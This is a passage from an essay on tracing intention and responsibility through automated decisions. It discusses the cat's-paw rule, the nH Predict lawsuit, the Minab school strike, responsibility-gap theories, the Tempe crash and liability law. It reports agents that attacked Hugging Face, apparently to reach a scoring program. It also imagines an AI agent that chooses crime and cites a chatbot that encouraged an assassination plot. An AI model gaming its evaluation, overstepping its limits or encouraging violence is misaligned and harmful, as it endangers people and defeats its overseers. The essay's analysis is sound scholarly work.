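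The man at Anscombe's pump who knows nothing about the poison is also an innocent agent, and the poisoner is the murderer. A reviewer is an innocent agent too if she approves a strike because a human planner has deliberately hidden the hospital's role from her. In these cases, someone else has the purpose that the last person to act lacks, and the last person's ignorance helps to show who that is.

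American employment law has a similar rule for decisions that go through a reviewer. Lawyers call it the "cat's paw" rule, after a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull roasting chestnuts out of a fire. The leading case involved Vincent Staub, a hospital technician who also served in the Army Reserve. In its judgment, reprinted by FindLaw, the Supreme Court relied on the version of events most favourable to Staub because the jury had believed him.

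Both of Staub's supervisors were hostile to his military service. One gave him a disciplinary warning for breaking a rule that, according to Staub, did not exist. The other told Linda Buck, the hospital's vice president of human resources, that Staub had violated the warning by leaving his desk without informing a supervisor. Buck had nothing against reservists. She reviewed Staub's personnel file and fired him. Staub complained that the first supervisor had invented the allegation behind the warning, but Buck kept to her decision without following up with that supervisor.

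A jury awarded Staub $57,640. An appeals court then ruled for the hospital, because Buck had not relied entirely on the supervisors. All eight Supreme Court justices who took part disagreed with the appeals court. Under the resulting rule, summarised in SCOTUSblog's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of bias against the military and intends the act to lead to a penalty such as dismissal, and if the act is legally a close enough cause of such a penalty.

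The court rejected the argument that Buck's independent judgement broke the connection between the supervisors' bias and the dismissal. If that argument held, an employer could protect itself by keeping a personnel official away from supervisors and asking that official to read an employee's file before firing the employee. The court found it implausible that Congress meant to allow such a defence, which closely resembles the claim that a decision must be acceptable because a person reviewed it.

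Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but thought the rule went too far. He would not have held an employer liable if its decision-maker learned that a report might be biased, investigated it reasonably, and found too little evidence to reject it. He pointed out that a judge who believes a witness hasn't let the witness decide the case. The majority replied that a supervisor, unlike a witness, acts on the employer's behalf.

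Software can stand in for the supervisors if someone rigged a score to get reservists fired. Buck would be the reviewer, the score on her screen would replace the false report, and the software would merely carry that person's purpose to her. The software wouldn't be an innocent agent either, because it isn't a legal person but a tool, like the laudanum.

The analogy fails if the software learned the pattern from old records. Suppose it was trained on years of unfair warnings and came to rate reservists as bad employees. The supervisors who wrote those warnings were biased, but they may have left before Staub arrived and never intended anything to happen to him. The engineers may not have known about the bias. The court's rule requires that someone wanted the penalty, and the court said that a foreseeable dismissal is not enough if dismissal wasn't the aim. Both doctrines can trace a purpose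 through people who don't share it, but only if someone had that purpose.

### One per cent of the estimated stay

UnitedHealth, an American insurer, used a program called nH Predict that predicts how many days of care a patient will need in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. Patients and bereaved families are suing the company, claiming that it used the program to deny care covered by their Medicare Advantage policies, a privately run form of the public health insurance for older Americans.

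According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news outlet STAT reported that managers had set clinical employees a goal of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, staff had almost no room for judgement. If it applied to an average across many patients, they could give one person longer but would have to shorten other stays to compensate.

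The company rejects this account of how it used the program. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson says that the tool does not make coverage decisions and is "used as a guide" to the care a patient may need. The company says that coverage depends on the government's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit.

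The company's description could be literally true even if STAT's report is correct. A doctor might make every coverage decision while colleagues who deal with the patient try to keep the stay close to the projection. In that case, the doctor's name on a refusal would not show that the goal had influenced the decision.

The goal would also be better evidence of what managers wanted than the program itself. A hospital might use a projection of 20 days to plan beds, but the projection starts to influence how long patients stay when managers ask staff to match it. If STAT's report is correct, the managers intended stays to match the projections, although they had no particular patient in mind. They may have believed the projections were accurate and wanted to prevent unnecessarily long stays, or they may have wanted to save money whether or not patients still needed care. One way to tell would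 be to look at what they did when a patient's doctors disagreed with the projection or a patient won an appeal.

The lawsuit may produce some of this evidence. In March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over documents about the program's development goals, its expected benefits, and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also disclose projected savings on this kind of care, and how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended it. It doesn't have to disclose the program's source code, data or rules. The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that the company's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using the program. The increase could fit either explanation, since it doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong.

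The court may never need to decide why managers wanted shorter stays. *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*, from Becker's, reports that the court dismissed several claims and kept those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. The company's policy documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, and the main question is whether they did. UnitedHealth could therefore win by proving that doctors made every decision, even if the doctors were following a goal whose purpose was never explained.

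The case is still far from a verdict. In May, the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence for their request to represent all affected patients. In August, the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) opposed the company's attempt to add a new defence about the premiums customers paid.

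### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children.

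The site's history is fairly well established. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Satellite images show that a wall separating them went up sometime between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own website, but the military database American planners used still listed the building as part of the base.

Most of what the public knows about the decision comes from officials who described an unpublished Pentagon investigation to journalists. The officials said an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the targeting database. The Decoder also reports that staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. American doctrine includes an optional further check of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone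 carried it out for the school.

The role of AI in the Minab school strike is disputed. The military was using Palantir's targeting system Maven, which included Anthropic's model Claude. Maven helped planners generate and rank targets, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the published reporting doesn't show that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Former military officials told the news outlet Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame because people had supplied the outdated data.

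The investigators reportedly found that excessive reliance on AI contributed. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, staff apparently expected Maven to notice outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

These accounts can be reconciled. People failed to correct the database, and other people may then have skipped checks because they thought the software would do them. Both would be human mistakes, but the second would probably not have happened without the software. People could each have relied on a check that nobody had made, as with the false report about the Chinese ship.

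According to Outlook India, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was directly responsible for the attack, but the American government denies responsibility. In October, The Straits Times reported that Pentagon officials planned to withhold their own report until at least after the November elections.

If the leaked findings are right, people in the chain intended to destroy a naval facility, and nothing published so far suggests that any of them intended to attack a school. The strike was intended under the first description but not the second. The missile apparently hit the building they had chosen, so in that sense it did what they intended. But the American definition would still make this an "unintended engagement", because the people inside were not the intended targets. This is a problem for the idea that machines should carry out the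 intentions of commanders and operators, because a weapon that works exactly as directed can't correct a commander's false belief about what is at the coordinates.

Himmelreich's argument is more useful when applied to the people who chose the pace of the campaign. The real error rate isn't public, but suppose they had known that one database entry in 200 was out of date in a way that mattered. They should then have expected about five mistaken targets among the first 1,000, without being able to say which. Someone who accepted such a rate would have controlled the risk to civilians, though not the strike on this school, and could fairly be asked to explain why the speed justified that risk.

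### Whether an organisation can intend what nobody in it does

If no individual had the purpose, the organisation may have had it. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can hold judgements and aims that differ from those of its members. Their argument relies on a problem with majority voting.

Suppose three managers at an insurer are considering a goal for the length of patients' stays. They agree that the goal is justified only if the software's projections are accurate, staff will still make exceptions, and the savings are worth the trouble.

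| | Projections are accurate | Staff will make exceptions | Savings are worth it | Adopt the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second manager | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The three managers unanimously reject the goal if they vote on it directly, but adopt it if they vote on each condition and act on the results. The second method lets the company give consistent reasons for its decision and apply them to the next case, but it also commits the company to a goal that all three consider a mistake. List and Pettit think that an organisation can act only through its members, but is still an agent in its own right if it forms aims in this way, acts on them and revises them in response to evidence.

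A sceptic could reply that the managers know what they are doing, since they have accepted the voting procedure, can see the result, and sign the policy. Each may wish the vote had gone differently and still intend to introduce the goal, just as a civil servant can intend to carry out a policy they voted against. On this view, "the company intends it" is shorthand for several people's intentions and the rules that connect them.

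The sceptic is right that nobody in this example can plead ignorance. But List and Pettit's view helps explain why an investigator might question all three managers and find none who thought the goal was a good idea. The reasons for the goal appear in the minutes, but no single manager believes all of them. The investigator would have to ask how the company reached its decision, as well as what each manager wanted.

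The argument is much weaker if the organisation never considered the question. The managers voted on accuracy, exceptions and savings. If the software had also learned to shorten the stays of patients who had no relatives to complain, the company would not have adopted that aim through any vote or procedure. There would be good evidence that the company accepted the practice only if it found out and kept the software anyway, and by then some of its managers would have accepted it too.

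The strike on Minab raises a similar problem. One analyst had noticed changes at the site, and the commanders wanted to destroy what they believed was a naval facility. The analyst's note never reached the database that planners used, so the American military as a whole had not judged that the building was a school. To conclude that it knowingly attacked a school, someone would have to combine the analyst's knowledge with the commanders' aim. In Staub's case, the Supreme Court avoided combining one employee's motive with another's act by attributing both the bias and the dismissal to the supervisors. If investigators could freely combine what different employees knew and wanted, they could find that almost any large organisation had intended almost any harm it caused.

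## Accountability for harm that nobody intended

Investigators may find no purpose behind a harmful action, even if someone lost a child or a month's rent because of it. Perhaps the reviewer did not know of the danger, the managers wanted something else, and the organisation never discussed the matter. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when blame for a harm seems due but no person meets the conditions for it.

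### Machines that learn on the job

Matthias, who introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004), began with ordinary products, where responsibility goes to whoever had control. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns the house down is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the user could not have expected it.

A machine that keeps learning while people use it complicates this. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower adjust themselves to the traffic in the building. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The argument that nobody is to blame has three premises:

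1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over it.
2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it follows, so its maker and its operator can't predict or control everything it does.
3. Nobody else has more control than they do.

Matthias concludes that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the machine's actions. He expects this responsibility gap to widen because he thinks society depends too heavily on such machines to give them up.

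Matthias dismissed human review in a footnote, using the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images. The "trivial solution", he wrote, would be for an expert to check every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but the program is meant for places that have no expert, and nobody would need the machine if every machine could have one. This argument doesn't hold for benefit offices and insurers, which employ people who can judge a case and buy software because it is faster or cheaper. His stronger reason for doubting human review is that people can't properly supervise a machine that has more information than they do or acts too fast for them to follow.

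### The surrendering soldiers

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about weapons. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. It hasn't mistaken them for anyone else. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime. Sparrow argues from four premises that nobody should use such a weapon:

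1. People can fight a war justly only if someone can properly answer for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, or if it makes choices they could not predict.
3. The commander is not responsible if the weapon really chooses its own targets.
4. The weapon is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that can't suffer.

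He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but don't fully understand what they are doing.

Sparrow accepts that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects armies to drop the requirement as combat gets faster and enemies attack the communication links. He also points out that approval may only shift the problem. A fighter pilot who shoots at an icon marked "hostile" relies on the software that marked it, and if the software was wrong, someone still has to be held responsible for that error.

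### The wish to punish someone

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher argues that compensation and punishment for harm raise different problems. Legislators can close a gap in compensation fairly easily, by making owners or manufacturers pay regardless of fault or by setting up an insurance fund. A gap in punishment is harder to close. Danaher expects robots to cause more and more harm, and he argues that people who suffer harm look for a culpable wrongdoer. But robots don't deserve punishment, and he thinks their makers usually won't either, because punishment requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence. People will therefore want to punish someone when nobody deserves it.

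Danaher predicts a mismatch between the punishment people want and the punishment they can justify. One danger is that they will settle for a scapegoat. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) challenges the moral intuitions behind the demand for punishment. Even if the argument succeeds, bereaved families and newspaper readers will probably keep those intuitions.

The premise about the makers is the one to check in each case, because a company that ignored repeated warnings may well have been grossly negligent, even if its product was unpredictable when the harm occurred.

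### Doubts about the gap

Matthias and Sparrow both rely on the idea that people aren't responsible for what they couldn't predict. Matthias considers a manufacturer who knows that 97 per cent of its lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance. He says this doesn't help assign responsibility, because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. But people are often responsible for risks even when they can't predict who will suffer. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) argues that if politicians and commanders deploy a weapon that they know, or should know, is unpredictable, they are morally responsible for the unjust harm it does. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility.

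Matthias could accept part of this, since he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings. The remaining disagreement is about what people are responsible for. Himmelreich holds the commander in his example responsible for taking the risk but not for the bombing of a particular truck, whereas Miller holds commanders responsible for the bad outcome as well.

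Sparrow objects that this treats a "smart" weapon like artillery, whose crews accept that some shells will land in the wrong place. He thinks the comparison fails if the weapon really makes its own choices, but he accepts that it still holds for existing weapons. His responsibility gap therefore arises only when a machine is independent enough to break the connection with its commander, and a machine can be unpredictable without being independent in that sense.

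Others would fill the gap by deciding in advance who is responsible. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, divides responsibility along the military chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever the robots do. A general who did so would have to face the families, explain the policy and perhaps resign. But volunteering can't make someone guilty of something they neither did nor intended, just as a mother doesn't become a thief by offering to go to prison in her son's place.

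Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology does not create a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* presents his reasoning as a dilemma. If blame can be traced to a human, that human is responsible and there is no gap. If it can't, nobody is a suitable target for blame, so it is a mistake to demand one, and there is still no gap.

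This reply works well for blame but less well for explanations. A claimant who is entitled to reasons is still entitled to them when the department buys software that nobody can explain, even if no official deserves blame for their absence.

Peter Königs accepts that autonomous machines create responsibility gaps but doubts that these need be a problem. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that troubles nobody. That seems to settle the matter by definition. If self-driving cars killed a tenth as many people as human drivers do, most people would probably accept some deaths for which nobody was to blame. A better objection to Königs is that organisations can create gaps on purpose. For example, a manager who would rather not answer for refusals has a reason to buy a system that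 leaves nobody to answer for them.

### Four gaps and one reviewer

Much of this dispute arises because "responsibility" can mean several things. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* describes four responsibility gaps that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished. The right-hand column shows what a reviewer could do about each.

| Gap | What is missing | What a reviewer could do |
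|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame or legal liability | Fill it only if she knew, or should have known, what was wrong and could have stopped it |
| Moral accountability | Someone who understands the action well enough to explain it | Explain why she approved it, but often not why the system proposed it |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | Pass on the explanation, if the agency has one |
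| Active responsibility | People who accept a duty to prevent harm and are able to carry it out | Stop the cases she recognises as wrong |

A reviewer can contribute most to active responsibility, which matters before the harm occurs. Organisations tend to mention the reviewer afterwards, when people are asking about the other three kinds of responsibility.

### The crash in Tempe

When there is a culpability gap, people may also blame whoever was nearest, even if that person had little control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish named this the moral crumple zone. One case she wrote about in 2019 is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the startled pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand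 at that height. Elish objects that concentrating on the operators in such cases draws attention away from the people who designed the system around them, though she doesn't claim that the operators are blameless.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety driver, so she was on the loop.

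The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time it lost the history it needed to predict her path. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. When it detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it waited a second before slowing the car, because the engineers had added a delay to prevent unnecessary braking. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, and a few months earlier it had reduced the crew from two people to one.

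Vasquez had repeatedly looked down at her phone. Police said she was streaming a television show, while her lawyers said she was only listening to it. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber for its poor safety culture and poor supervision of its drivers, and Arizona for its weak oversight of testing.

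Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2020, a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to endangerment, which in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to serious danger, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez doesn't fit Elish's description perfectly. Unlike a reviewer who isn't shown the hospital in a strike plan, she could have seen the danger by looking up. Even so, watching a car that nearly always drives itself is the kind of work Bainbridge said people can't keep up for long, and Uber had removed the second person and the backup brakes. The law held someone accountable for Herzberg's death although nobody had intended it, but the only person convicted of a crime was the one with the least say over how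 the car worked.

Some local people were still angry. In December 2018, The New York Times reported that residents of nearby Chandler had thrown rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. The vans belonged to Waymo, a different company. This is roughly what one would expect from Danaher's argument.

### Whom people blame

Experiments are better evidence of how people assign blame than one prosecution is. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked participants about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while two drivers, human or machine, shared control. If only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. If a human and a machine both made mistakes, as in the Tempe crash, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore be too lenient towards faulty cars.

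In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked about 160 people in Britain and the United States to read one of three stories in which an AI hacks bank accounts. The stories varied in how much the AI decided for itself. Participants then rated how much the AI and its user were to blame, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

| What happened in the story | Average blame for the AI | Average blame for the user |
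|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 47 | 87 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose to hack | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the method | 73 | 49 |

Participants blamed the AI much more when it had chosen the illegal method. Whether the AI had also chosen the goal made almost no difference. More surprisingly, the user in the last row, who had requested neither the money nor the hacking, still received about as much blame as the user who set the goal.

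In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. Participants consistently saw the human as more of a cause than an AI that had done the same thing. When the researchers added the AI's developer to the story, participants saw the developer as an important cause too. They attributed less to the user but no less to the AI. An organisation that wants the public to focus on a reviewer or user therefore has a reason to leave the developer out of its account.

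These were short stories about an obvious crime, and none included a reviewer. A study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) comes closer. More than 1,300 American adults acted as jurors in an imaginary lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. When the radiologist had worked without AI, 56 per cent sided with the patient over the bleed and 65 per cent over the cancer. When an AI had found the problem and the radiologist had disagreed with it, these figures rose to 73 and 79 per cent. The radiologist was not significantly protected when the AI had missed the problem too.

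A doctor who expects to face such a jury has a good reason to follow the AI, even when her own judgement is better. In the brain bleed case, telling jurors how often the AI raised false alarms reduced the share who sided with the patient to about half. Hospitals that want doctors to disagree with an AI when it is wrong should therefore record the AI's mistakes as well as the doctors'.

### Liability without intention

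Courts have long held people liable for harm they did not intend. To win an ordinary negligence case, an injured person must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant fell below a reasonable standard, and that this caused the harm. The harm must also have been reasonably foreseeable. Danaher reports the legal scholar Ryan Calo's concern that a learning robot might do something its manufacturer could not have foreseen.

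Courts don't usually require people to foresee every detail, though. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy suffered severe burns when a lamp fell in and exploded. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but the House of Lords held the employer liable because a burn from a lamp was foreseeable. By the same reasoning, a developer that should have expected its robot to collide with children might be liable even if the robot injures a child in a novel way.

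Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, because it requires awareness of the risk. Strict liability requires neither purpose nor carelessness. Legislators and courts have applied it to dangerous animals and defective products, and the EU's product liability directive of 2024 expressly covers software. Without such a rule, the victim may have to bear the loss. *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents* (Waltermann, 2021) gives an example from German contract law, in which a software agent breaks a contract and the other party goes uncompensated if the operator can show they did nothing wrong themselves.

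Strict liability under the EU directive covers death, injury and damage to property or data, but not purely financial losses. A pedestrian injured by a defective car could use it against the manufacturer, but someone whose benefits were stopped by mistake would need another rule.

Many legal rules depend on what a defendant knew or intended. An AI program has no such states of mind, so a company using one might escape liability under these rules. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging the program's conduct by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and making the people and companies behind it responsible for meeting them. They argue that a company should not be able to lower its duties by replacing an employee with software.

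A politician who sues for defamation in the United States generally has to prove that the publisher knew the story was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to the politician, there may be nobody who knew about the story. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, a court could consider whether the company took reasonable precautions against such inventions, and human review might be one of them. The company could then cite the review as evidence of care without having to show that the reviewer shared anyone's purpose.

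California's lawsuit against OpenAI also concerns precautions. The state sued on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. To decide whether that is true, a court would have to consider what OpenAI should have expected, but not whether 700 AI agents had intentions.

How precisely OpenAI had to foresee the attack could matter a great deal. The company might argue that nobody could have predicted that its agents would coordinate an attack on this particular platform. The state might reply that OpenAI only had to foresee that agents given impossible exercises would look for a way out of them. The investigators' finding that most of the agents seemed to be seeking information about the scoring program would then help show what a careful developer would have guarded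 against.

### Commanders and states

Military practice goes further than most civilian law. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler cites the US Navy's rule that a captain is responsible for her ship even while asleep in her cabin. If the crew causes a collision through negligence, she loses her command because she failed to build a crew that could act responsibly without her. Filler argues that any accountability gap in military AI likewise results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice. He worries that leaders will use AI as a "moral car wash" that makes violence feel technically authorised rather than their own.

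Sparrow's worry about unfair punishment has less force here, because the captain controlled the training and organisation of the crew, and losing a command is a lighter punishment than prison. The worry would have more force if a court convicted her of killing people on the other ship.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility in the Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), military commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The commander need not have wanted the crime, but a subordinate must have committed one. If a weapon kills civilians and no subordinate had the state of mind that the crime requires, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for.

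A state's responsibility doesn't depend on finding a guilty individual. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, argues that when a state's armed forces use an autonomous weapon, whatever the weapon does is an act of the state, including attacks its user did not intend. Otherwise, she warns, it could become impossible to establish that a state had broken the laws of war. To be responsible, the state must also have breached an obligation. For the school in Minab, a court would have to decide whether American forces took the precautions the law requires, such as doing everything feasible to verify the target. It could do so without establishing what any analyst or commander intended.

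### Crimes that depend on a state of mind

A prosecutor can't always avoid the question of intention. The ICC Statute makes it a war crime to direct attacks *intentionally* against civilians. Under its general rule, people intend a result if they mean to bring it about or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. In 2009, judges in the Jean-Pierre Bemba case held that merely accepting a risk is not enough. The earlier tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had convicted people under a broader rule that included recklessness.

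Gaeta argues that the person who uses an autonomous weapon always carries out the physical act of the attack, even if the weapon strikes something the user did not intend, so the user can't claim that the machine did it. But this argument covers only the physical part of the crime. For the mental part, she cites the legal scholar Marta Bo. The difficulty there is that a user who can't foresee what the weapon will do lacks the knowledge that intent requires.

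If the screen tells the reviewer in Maoz's example that the strike will almost certainly damage the children's hospital, a prosecutor has evidence of what she knew. The Statute also covers launching an attack while knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive. If the screen leaves the hospital out, she hasn't committed either crime, even if the same number of children die. Similarly, the planners' apparent mistake about the building in Minab would be a defence to a charge of intentionally attacking civilians.

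Bo thinks programmers might be guilty of war crimes in some cases, because they partly determine how a weapon will behave and may be able to foresee a crime. Gaeta doubts this because a war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, and programmers usually finish their work in peacetime, before anyone knows where the army will use the weapon. She suggests programmers might instead be criminally responsible for seriously failing in a duty to check whether a new weapon is lawful, although international law currently places that duty on states.

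Civilian crimes can raise the same problem. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines an AI agent that has a lawful goal but decides to commit a crime and hires people online to carry out parts of it. The people it hires may not know that they are taking part in a crime, the user never asked for one, and the AI can't have a guilty mind in law.

Krook also discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence in 2021. When Chail told a chatbot companion that he planned to kill the Queen, it replied, "That's very wise." A person who encourages a crime, even in a few words, can be as guilty as the one who commits it, but only if the encouragement is intentional.

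His remedy is to add other offences. Users who deliberately get around an AI's safeguards would commit a crime of intent, while users and hired workers would be strictly liable for risks that are "common knowledge". The first offence still ties punishment to intent, but the second could punish a courier who had no idea what was in the parcel, unless courts interpreted "common knowledge" very narrowly. It might close the gap by creating a new crumple zone, with the people at the bottom of the chain taking the blame.

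### Whether compensation is enough

If victims receive money and engineers fix the fault, it may not seem to matter that nobody deserves blame. Accident investigation works partly on this principle. The board that investigated the Tempe crash looks for causes in order to prevent future accidents, and American law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. People are more likely to admit mistakes if they don't expect to go to prison for them.

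New Zealand has separated compensation from blame more thoroughly than most countries. Since 1974, a public scheme has paid for injuries from accidents without requiring proof of fault, and in return injured people generally can't sue for compensation. But patients still needed somewhere to ask what went wrong, and in 1994 the country created a commissioner to investigate their complaints.

Charles Vincent and colleagues found similar evidence in a 1994 survey of 227 British patients and relatives who were taking legal action over medical treatment. Many wanted not only money but also an explanation, or to stop the same thing happening to someone else. People who are suing may prefer to mention these motives rather than the money, but demanding reasons can also have practical results. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* describes how people express their reactions to harm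 partly to get others to recognise it, apologise and change what they do.

Sparrow makes the strongest claim for victims, that the relatives of someone killed in war are entitled to know why the person died, who is responsible, and what reasons the responsible person had. Taken literally, this standard is too strict, since even an artillery crew has no reason for killing the particular civilian whose house a stray shell hits. But the people who ordered the shelling had reasons for accepting that risk and can explain them. The parents in Minab could receive a truthful answer of this kind even if nobody meant to kill their children. It would have to come from the people who decided how fast to attack and how much checking to do, because a reviewer who trusted the database can explain only why she trusted it.

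Decisions about benefits or insurance are different from accidents. An official who refuses a claim is applying a rule to a particular person, so there should be a reason for refusing that person, and the claimant needs to know it to challenge the refusal. Explaining why the agency considers a 2 per cent error rate acceptable would not help. Back payments would have compensated Robert Austin and his daughter in Texas for the food they went without, but until somebody could explain the refusals, he could not know whether his next application would fail too.

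## Ways to tie an automated action to a person's intention

An agency can explain a refusal much more easily if someone decided on the reasons before the software acted. Several proposals try to ensure this, so that anyone who later asks who intended the action, and why, can question a person or consult a record.

### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners and diplomats called for "meaningful human control" over weapons for years without agreeing on what the phrase meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave it a philosophical definition, starting from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe phobia who stays indoors while a neighbour lies injured in the street fails the first condition,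 because they can't go out even when they have a strong reason to. Someone acting under brainwashing fails the second.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which a person acts, and adapt both conditions to the person and machine together. They call the first condition *tracking*. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so that its behavior would change if they did. They give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by looking for snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. The software gave the right answers but failed this condition, because it was tracking the snow and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

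The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. The person doesn't have to be present when the harm happens, just as a drunk driver's responsibility for a crash goes back to the decision to drink.

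In one case that passes the test for meaningful control, a commander knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war but uses it anyway to gain a military advantage. The weapon tracks her reasons, even though they are bad, and responds to the features of the battlefield that she cares about. The attack is traceable to her because she understands the weapon and knows that others may hold her to account. Meaningful control therefore doesn't make an action acceptable, but here it makes the person behind the attack and her reasons easy to establish.

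Suppose a weapon can't tell ambulances from trucks. Its programmers know this but think its use is the commander's responsibility. The commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon, and it destroys an ambulance. Tracking fails because the commander's wish to spare ambulances made no difference to what the weapon did. Tracing fails because nobody both knew the weapon's limits and accepted responsibility for its use.

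Adding a reviewer would not necessarily change this. In Maoz's example, the system would have proposed using the hospital regardless of what the reviewer thought about attacking hospitals. Unless somebody else understood how the plan worked, the strike fails both conditions even though an alert reviewer approved it.

The definition also doesn't specify whose reasons a system should track. A self-driving car can be under meaningful human control because it obeys traffic rules that legislators wrote, even when its passenger would prefer that it didn't. This is sensible for cars, but it means a system can meet the definition without anyone having established whose purpose a particular action served.

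### Whether anyone can measure it

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that designers must first decide which reasons matter and how reliably a system must respond to them. In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues noted that nobody had yet specified general properties that would put the two conditions into practice, and proposed some. One is that people's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system, which would rule out a moral crumple zone.

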